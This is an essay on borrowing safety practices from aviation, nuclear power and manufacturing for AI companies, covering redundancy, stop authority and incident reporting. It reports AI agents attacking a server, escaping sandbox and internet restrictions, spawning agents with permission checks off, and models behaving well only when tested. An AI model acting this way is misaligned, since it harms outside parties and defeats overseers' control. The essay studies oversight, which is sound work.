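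United Airlines Flight 232 had three redundant hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. In July 1989 a fan disc in the tail engine broke apart over Iowa, and because the pipes of all three systems ran close together in the tail, the aircraft lost all its hydraulic fluid. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines. An off-duty instructor for that type of aircraft was among the passengers, and the captain let him work the throttles. The plane crashed on landing, but more than half the people aboard survived. All three hydraulic systems had failed, and these people survived because the crew improvised and the captain accepted help from whoever had the skill.

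An AI company's safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model has three: training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that reads its logs. If the filter and the monitor depend on the same flag, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, they are closer to one safeguard than two. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, it may miss the same things. The company can reduce the overlap by using a differently trained model as the monitor, storing logs where no agent can change them, and giving separate teams control of separate safeguards. It can also switch off one safeguard in a test and see whether the others still catch the problem.

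The 5% is only an illustration. Nuclear analysts estimate beta from the operating records of many similar pumps and valves, and no AI company has records like that. The true figure could be far higher against an opponent who looks for the shared weakness.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, and he identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in.

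Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and he thought nobody could have been expected to foresee the combination.

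Perrow did not think better management could solve this. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, because no rulebook covers every interaction, but a tightly coupled one needs people to carry out drilled responses exactly, because they have no time for anything else. He thought an organisation could not do both. Adding safeguards may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates the builders had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, though he thought people could live with aviation and improve it.

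Scott Sagan, a political scientist, then compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. The military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental war, so this should have been an easy case for reliability theory. Sagan found far more close calls than he had expected, and some came from the safeguards. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the Air Force would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, as it would in a Soviet attack.

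Sagan also doubted that organisations learn as well as reliability theorists hoped. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a satellite for a missile from Cuba while running a test tape that simulated such a launch. In 1979, exercise data again got into a live warning system, and its displays showed a large Soviet attack. Sagan thought that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame made it hard to learn from such incidents. His later article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) added that people may check less carefully when they know somebody else is also checking, and may take more risks when they feel well protected. An AI company could have both problems if its launch reviewers relied on the monitoring team while the monitoring team relied on the filters.

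La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had misrepresented his group's work. The group had described how some organisations achieved unusually good safety records, but had never promised that copying those organisations would prevent accidents. It also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because it had watched aircraft carrier crews switch between strict hierarchy and local judgement as conditions changed.

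The safety record of nuclear weapons doesn't show which side is right. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion when Sagan wrote, but reliability theorists can credit the safeguards while he credits luck. If the risk had been constant, 48 years without such an explosion would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 16 years. Perrow's claim that accidents will happen "sooner or later" is even harder to test because it has no time limit.

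Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that ordinary bad management was enough to explain Perrow's best-known example. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned that this could cause serious damage, so he had foreseen much of the combination of failures that Perrow thought was unforeseeable. His warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

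Hopkins seems right about that accident, but Perrow's two properties are still useful for deciding what to change. Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointed out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so an error usually leaves time to correct it. AI companies can make the same kind of choice when they decide whether an agent may act before a person has checked the action, whether it may start other agents, and how many agents share a network. Delays and separation make agents less productive, but unlike an additional safeguard, they still help when nobody anticipated the failure.

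### Whether the practices transfer to AI

American reactors typically shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and operators save many larger changes for these shutdowns. Robinson oversaw 12 launches in at most three and a half years, an average of at least one every three and a half months. A review that takes a year at a nuclear plant could still be unfinished when an AI company replaces the model under review.

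AI companies can partly choose how fast they move, so the harder problem is how little they know about what could go wrong. A reactor engineer who asks whether a change could cause a new type of accident can start from well-understood physics and a long list of accidents that other people have analysed. AI developers have no such list for a new model, and more training may give it abilities they did not predict, so their answer to the same question will be much closer to a guess.

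Testing is also less informative for an AI model than for a valve, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports Robinson's warning that the latest models may recognise a safety test and behave well during it, then behave differently in real use. Aviation inspectors have no method for certifying a part that may do this.

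Robinson doesn't claim that borrowed practices are enough. His essay also demanded new science, before companies build more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is looking. According to Zvi, Robinson said on The Ezra Klein Show that the trouble with alignment (making a model want what its developers intend) is that "we don't know how". In the radio interview, he said that when a model is better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in, the company has to depend on the model wanting to do the right thing.

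Zvi agreed with both demands but thought Robinson had underestimated the problem. In his view, the safety culture Robinson describes is what companies needed six months ago, and it will not be enough for systems much more intelligent than people. He also rejected Robinson's claim that the need is new, arguing that a company has to prepare for the models it is about to build as well as the ones it has.

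Zvi is probably right about superintelligence, but most of the failures at AI companies so far have involved things engineers do understand, such as a filter flag nobody reviewed, permission checks somebody had turned off, and an automatic stop that didn't work. People who have worked in a nuclear control room or an aircraft hangar would recognise all of these problems, and change control and drills are well suited to them.

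The borrowed practices need some adjustment. Airline pilots who want to fly a different type of airliner have to qualify on it, however many hours they have on the old one. A company could similarly treat each substantially more capable model as a new type and retest every assumption in the safety case instead of relying on earlier results. It should also be careful about which part of the nuclear industry it imitates, because the industry's record includes Chernobyl, and the American industry had to reform itself after Three Mile Island.

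### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems early and learning from how people use them. Robinson blamed it for much of what he disliked. His central objection, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get larger as the systems become more capable.

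His argument depends on whether a company can recover from its worst error. He told his radio interviewer that the approach had worked well for chatbots. An agent that acts in the world can do more damage, and the worst case is an irreversible loss of control. 爱范儿 reports that Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as seeing a real risk of such a loss in the near future. If Christiano was right, Robinson wrote, "the time for trial and error is over", because a company might not get a second try.

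Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he thought had perhaps made sense briefly in the time of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He then narrowed his objection, saying that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that some release products with flaws they already know about, which gets products out sooner without helping the company learn faster. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, calling iterative deployment "a massive success". If it has now become too dangerous to continue much further, roon wrote, people will have learned that through iterative deployment.

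Brundage answered that people mean many different things by the term. He had no regrets if it meant getting some real-world experience instead of holding systems back forever, but he did regret "giving license to sloppiness".

Roon has a point, because aviation, which Robinson wants AI companies to copy, learned much of what it knows from crashes. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that aviation and the nuclear industry learned through disasters that killed thousands of people. But each crash destroyed one or two aircraft, and investigators and the rest of the industry were still there to learn from it. Roon's argument works only if people can recover from the failure that shows them they have gone too far, and Robinson doubts that they can.

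Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left the company in July, took a position between them. He called the core of Robinson's critique, that AI companies had not adopted enough of the safety engineering used in other fields, "substantial and correct". But he did not think the older approach had been a mistake from the start. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier, for models with the abilities of 2025, could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every AI company had to improve. Robinson said something similar about chatbots. Achiam's view does not explain how a company could have noticed, before the incidents, that its practices were out of date.

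Brundage's distinction is the most useful one for planning a launch. Before releasing a model, the company can list the flaws it already knows about, then list what it expects to learn from real users that it couldn't learn from a closed test. If the second list is empty, the company can't justify the release as a way of learning.

But delaying releases wouldn't have prevented the incidents that Robinson cites. According to 爱范儿, the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the one that got around its internet restrictions was still in training. OpenAI was learning by trial and error before any customer had access. For safety purposes, a model that can act on the internet during training is already deployed, so the company needs to do its reviews and drills before training starts.

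## Who can stop the work, and what they are rewarded for

Reviews and drills help only if somebody can act on a bad result. That requires stop authority, the recognised right of a person or team to halt work on safety grounds without permission from those who want it to continue. Toyota's assembly workers have a form of this authority, and even the most junior sailors had it on the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied.

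### The cord and the flight deck

A Toyota worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope above the line or pushes a button. According to the company's description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a numbered lamp then lights up on a large board and a supervisor hurries over to help. Meanwhile the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, and stops there only if the worker and supervisor haven't solved the problem.

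Because of this delay, most pulls lose very little production. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, according to the BBC's *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). If each pull had stopped the whole plant for a minute, it would have lost 33 hours of production a week.

Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, also had a cord, and they pulled it twice a week. The comparison is crude, because the plants built different vehicles and the figures aren't adjusted for the number of workers. But it is hard to believe that Toyota had a thousand times as many problems. The BBC blamed the difference on generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

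Jeff Liker, who co-wrote a book on Toyota's culture, gave a fuller explanation in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007, since updated). Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders who were free to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then decided to compare the plant with another that built the same trucks without team leaders, and said it would abolish the role unless the team leaders proved their value. Liker thinks the old culture won, and that Ford's approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

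On an aircraft carrier there may be no time to wait for a supervisor. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), based on observations of two carriers under four captains, reports that even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had the authority to suspend flight operations immediately, and in the right circumstances was obliged to. Superiors might review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they would not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one for being right.

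An AI company needs both delayed and immediate stops. A training run regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and stopping there loses little work. So a researcher who sees something odd could raise an alert that gives the on-call engineer until the next checkpoint to explain it. If the engineer can't, the run stops. When an agent is attacking somebody's server, waiting could allow more harm, so whoever sees it should be able to cut it off immediately.

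People who can stop a task can't always delay the schedule. Rochlin and colleagues followed one aircraft carrier after the Navy cut two weeks from its preparation for deployment to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers called the Navy a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready until the situation was already very dangerous. AI companies could easily end up with the same arrangement if they let any engineer stop a test without giving anyone the authority to delay a launch.

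### What makes the right real

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, points out that a worker who pulls the cord gets unwelcome attention immediately, because a lamp shows the worker's station number and a supervisor comes over. If the worker does nothing, the consequences come later and fall on somebody else. Most people will therefore keep quiet unless managers change those incentives. Graban thinks the supervisor's behavior after a worker has been wrong twice in a row matters most.

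He suggests asking whether anyone has used the right in the past month, and what happened to them. At an AI company, a new head of safety could ask about the last few times somebody stopped a run or a launch, then find out where those people work now. If nobody has stopped one, people are probably afraid to, because it's unlikely that nothing has gone wrong at a company that trains frontier models.

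Managers should expect most stops to prove unnecessary. A pause that would prevent an accident is worth making whenever the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the cost of the accident, is greater than the cost of the pause. If a day's pause costs $2 million and the accident would cost $1 billion, the company should stop for any alarm with more than a 0.2% chance of being real. At that threshold, 499 stops in 500 would be false alarms. A manager who stops only when an accident is more likely than not is using a threshold 250 times too high.

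The people who want to continue must therefore prove that it is safe. On the evening before the Challenger launch, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, which the engineers couldn't do with the data they had. The same burden of proof should apply to restarting work, because a stop achieves little if the project manager can cancel it right away. Whoever wants to resume should write down what caused the alarm and why it is safe to go on, and somebody outside the project should have to agree.

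### A separate team or safety staff everywhere

A company can put its safety staff in a separate team or spread them among the teams that build products. Staff inside a product team hear about decisions early and understand the system, but they share a manager and a deadline with the people they may need to stop. A separate team is more independent and can notice dangers that cross departments, but it may hear about a design only when changing it would take a lot of rework.

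A Bloomberg column carried by Mint in March 2026 estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, worked full time on making AI safe. The companies had declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

The estimate could have been too low or too high. Glass.ai missed people whose profiles didn't mention safety, but it also counted temporary fellows and bug bounty participants, who aren't really full-time staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but again gave no figures, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic, with 119 people in the estimate, objected that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function".

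That is a fair objection to the count, but it also makes Anthropic's claim impossible to check. If everybody works on safety, an outsider can't tell how much of anyone's day is spent on it. The companies could settle this by publishing a definition of safety work and a figure for it. Headcount is also a poor measure of who can stop the work, since one person who can halt a launch may matter more than a hundred who can only advise against it.

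OpenAI's Preparedness team is also the subject of a dispute over whether safety staff should work in a separate team or be spread across the company. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the decision as streamlining before a public share sale.

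OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) had repeated the original report without asking OpenAI for comment, and she later said she should have asked. She added that the two accounts agree on the main fact, that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

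So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. It matters more whether one person still sees all the risks together and can stop a model because of them. OpenAI would presumably name Jain. But Adnkronos reports in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, has moved to work on AI that improves itself. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, a sandbox that failed and agents that acted without authorisation. With responsibility divided by subject, each expert could decide that the serious part of such an incident was outside their own subject.

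Adnkronos treats the change as part of a pattern, because OpenAI has also dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams since 2024. The end of the Mission Alignment team is weak evidence for that pattern, because it probably did little to reduce anyone's power to stop a launch. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team had seven employees, whom OpenAI moved to other teams, and that its purpose was to promote the company's mission.

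Most companies would probably do best with safety staff in every product team and a small central group that can overrule the team's manager. The central group should be responsible for anything that crosses departments, such as the flag that disabled both Anthropic's filters and their logging.

### Who the head of safety reports to

Each possible boss has an obvious conflict or handicap:

| The head of safety reports to | For | Against |
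|---|---|---|
| The head of research | Understands the models and controls the computing power | Usually wants the training run to continue |
| The chief executive | Can settle a dispute between departments quickly | Has to satisfy investors and beat competitors |
| The board | Doesn't run launches and can dismiss the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on managers for information |

OpenAI seems to have moved towards the first. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. In August OpenAI called Jain its head of safety without saying whom she reported to. If she reports to that executive, she must take her objections to the person responsible for the research she objects to.

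Being close to the research leadership didn't protect an earlier team. In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. One of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. The other, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had come second to shiny products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after the promise.

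This was one side's account, from someone who was leaving, but OpenAI's promise was public and included a number, so it should have been easy to verify. OpenAI could have published how much computing power the team received each quarter. A company that makes such a pledge should let the safety team use its share without asking. Otherwise, the team has to persuade the product teams every time it wants to run an experiment.

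Staff also need to know who is in charge. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked in 2025 about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on catastrophic risks, a spokesperson said the group had already been under a new leader for two months. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former employee who "could never really tell what we had promised", whether OpenAI had done it or who was working on it. An employee in that position would have trouble knowing whom to ask to stop the work.

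The best-known attempt by a board to use its power over an AI company came in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave little further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

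It is doubtful that the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman was a failed attempt to stop unsafe work. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the company's new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it about safety has a reason to dismiss him even if it isn't worried about a particular product.

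The episode does show that a board's legal power is worth little if the staff and the main investor can leave together. It also shows the danger of relying on a single drastic intervention. A sailor who halts flight operations delays some landings, but nobody loses their job. OpenAI's directors had to persuade hundreds of people to accept the loss of their leader, and they barely tried. A board would do better with smaller powers that it uses regularly, such as delaying one launch or ordering an outside review.

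Anthropic has part of this. According to its transparency page, an independent trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects some of its directors and can in time appoint a majority. Anthropic also shares its Risk Reports with the board and the trust, but sharing a report with them is different from requiring their approval for a launch. For day-to-day work, a sensible arrangement is for the head of safety to report to the chief executive, with a right to go straight to the board. If the chief executive overrules a stop, the board should receive the reasons in writing before work resumes.

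### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can decide beforehand what will make it stop work, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. The argument for deciding beforehand is that people judge a danger less fairly when a finished model is waiting and a competitor has just released its own. The objection is that nobody can write a good rule for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic tried the first approach in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic removed this pledge on 24 February 2026.

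Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it published the new version. Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models had appeared. Some safeguards required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped.

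Anthropic's central reason was competition. It thought that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a level, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause.

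The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It turned the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. If it decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger rivals already create, its board and trust must approve the report.

Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A company has more to lose by releasing such a model if it has pledged not to, and a real pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious. Reporting that the risk is high and justifying the release anyway won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because outsiders review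 its reports only in narrow circumstances.

On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to accept the change, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the pledge had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for a global catastrophe. The second extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

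The pledge was weaker than many people believed, but it had an effect without ever causing a pause. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters. An obligation can make people finish their safety work early so that they never have to stop. A public goal that the company is allowed to miss will probably motivate them less, and Anthropic has now told its staff that it will reconsider an obligation when meeting it becomes too expensive.

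According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new policy as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses tells his sailors to tie him to the mast because he knows he will make a terrible decision when he hears the Sirens. The same reasoning supports fixing safety thresholds in advance. It is strongest when someone else enforces the thresholds, but Anthropic could always change its own, and it issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

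Better thresholds would avoid some of these problems. A company can set a limit on something it already measures, such as the amount of training, and review the model when it reaches that limit. If an outside evaluator decides whether the model is dangerous, the company has less opportunity to avoid an answer that would cost it money. OpenAI has a similar difficulty with its own limits. Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) reported that the Hugging Face attack had led experts to suggest OpenAI might already have passed them.

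Williams and Freund also argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in an essay in November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the essay proposed letting regulators block training as well as releases, and announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. The delay shows that the company can stop without a pledge, but Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long.

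### Pay, promotion and shares

Outsiders know very little about how AI companies decide pay and promotion, so there is no good AI case to examine here. But if a company promotes people for launching products, anyone who delays a launch hurts their colleagues' chances of promotion, even if those colleagues are polite about it.

If bonuses depend on having few incidents, people will report fewer of them, and if bonuses depend on finding many problems, testers will file trivial ones. It is better to reward work that somebody else can check, such as fixing a flaw and testing the fix. Part of product managers' pay should also depend on this work, or they will treat safety as another department's target. Companies should not judge a safety team by how fast products ship, because that would repeat the mistake of Ford's finance department.

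Shares are a bigger problem, because they give even the safety staff a reason to want the launch. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Employees may fear that a delay will cost them a lot of money, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose when Anthropic announced a delay that month. One rise doesn't show how investors would react to a long pause, or to one that a junior engineer had started.

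Anthropic already keeps its trustees free of financial stake in the company. It could apply some of the same reasoning to the few employees who make the final decision to stop work, by paying them more in cash and less in shares. If it does give them shares, it could make them wait several years to sell, so that they would lose far more from a disaster than from a late launch.

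## Reporting problems without punishment

Someone with the authority to halt a training run can't act on a problem they haven't heard about. The people who notice problems first are usually engineers, operators and contractors several levels below them, and most have a reason to keep quiet.

### Why bad news stops on its way up

People dislike passing on bad news even when they had nothing to do with it. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, volunteers learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. The volunteers told him more readily and more fully when the news was good.

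At work, bad news is often about the boss's own project. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and others thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is small, but the second reason matters because a promise not to punish anyone doesn't address it.

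If warnings have to pass through five managers, and each passes on 80% of those they hear, only about a third (0.8^5) reach the top. Those that do are often milder, because each manager leaves out whatever sounds alarmist. In June 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had alerts that nobody passed on. A reporting system lets employees send warnings to the top without going through each manager.

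### The aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

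The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. An AI company that wants a similar system has to make the same five choices.

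An AI company should ask people to report anything they consider unsafe, whether or not it caused harm or broke a rule. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can already report to NASA on those terms. The company should give examples, such as an agent that tried to reach a forbidden address, a filter that was off for an hour, or a test result that somebody left out of a launch review. If people must first decide whether an event is serious, they will decide that most aren't and won't report them.

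Who receives the reports matters more, because it determines whether people trust the system. NASA, which receives aviation safety reports, cannot fine anyone or ground a pilot. At an AI company, the recipient should be outside the reporter's line of management and have no part in decisions about pay or dismissal. The department that investigates leaks is a particularly bad choice, since employees it questions will wonder whether it is following up on a safety report or looking for a leaker.

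Reporters also need protection, and NASA's has two parts. It removes names and other identifying details before a report enters its database, and it returns a dated receipt to the reporter. If the FAA separately finds out about a violation, the pilot can produce the receipt and usually escape the penalty, though the violation may stay on record. This immunity has limits:

- The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
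- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The deadline gives pilots a reason to report promptly, before they know whether anyone else noticed the problem. The exclusions stop the system from becoming an amnesty, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached.

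NASA aims to have its analysts read each report within three working days, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. Three working days is too slow for a report about an agent attacking someone's server, so an AI company needs a person on duty to read reports within the hour. It also needs a separate, slower process for working out causes.

NASA shares the lessons from reports with the people who file them. It publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with anonymous accounts in the reporters' own words. It also publishes a database that anyone can search. Staff who see a report lead to a change have evidence that reporting isn't futile.

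The system has weaknesses that would also affect an AI company's version. People choose what to report, so NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens. Anonymity would also be harder to protect at an AI company. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, while one estimate put the combined full-time safety staff of four leading AI companies at fewer than 400. If only six people work on a particular model's sandbox, removing the author's name from a report about it does little to hide who wrote it. AI companies could partly solve this by sending their reports to a shared outside body, which could combine them before publishing anything.

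### Why more reports can be good news

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams, discovered by accident that error counts can be misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. She surveyed nurses about their units' leadership and teamwork, while investigators spent six months collecting errors from charts and staff reports. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units. Edmondson had expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded rates were higher.

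She suspected that the better teams were more willing to admit errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. Nurses in some units expected managers to blame them, while those in others talked about errors as a normal part of complicated work. The units where people talked openly mostly had high recorded error rates.

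The study covered only eight units, so it can't rule out that some well-led teams really did make more errors. But it shows that nobody could have identified the safest unit by picking the one with the fewest recorded errors.

Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) examined 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting a mistake, without others holding it against them. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from errors and feedback, and teams that learned more received better performance ratings from others in the company. It is uncertain which caused which, since success may also make people more relaxed about admitting mistakes.

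A change in Danish law gives more direct evidence about reporting. Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk punishment for reporting that two aircraft had come too close together, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 parliament made such reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, except in cases of gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year after the change. Nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that would previously have gone unreported, because the airspace can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year.

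The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an AI company has 200 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 150 and staff report 40%. Reports triple from 20 to 60 even though the company has fewer incidents. To judge whether reports rose because people are speaking up more, managers can look at events that are hard to hide, such as complaints from outside companies attacked by the AI company's agents. If those are falling while reports of minor problems rise, people are probably speaking up more. If both are rising, the company may be having more incidents.

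The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The same reasoning applies to this figure, which is frightening but means little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. A company that recorded no such incidents might be worse at noticing them. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the figure as an accusation. He has reason to, since outsiders suffered some of the harm, but other companies' lawyers will notice that OpenAI would have had less to admit if it had recorded fewer incidents.

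Aviation avoids part of this problem by giving immunity only to individuals, and only for less serious events. A state could do the same for AI, protecting the engineer who reports a loss of control while leaving the company liable for the damage. It could also impose larger penalties for incidents a company failed to record, so that the company would not benefit legally from recording fewer of them.

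### Who decides what counts as reckless

Even a just culture punishes recklessness, so no company can promise immunity for everything, and somebody has to tell recklessness apart from honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason suggested a substitution test, in which the company considers whether another competent person with the same training would plausibly have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person who did it will achieve little, because the next person is likely to do it too.

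The Anthropic employee whose agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off would probably pass this test, because the agent was following old instructions that nobody had revisited. A researcher who switched off logging to meet a deadline, after a colleague had explained the danger, would fail it. Shortcuts that everyone in a team takes because the official procedure is too slow fall between these two cases. Punishing one person for such a shortcut mostly teaches the rest to hide it. The manager should fix the procedure, explain the risk, and discipline people only if they keep taking the shortcut.

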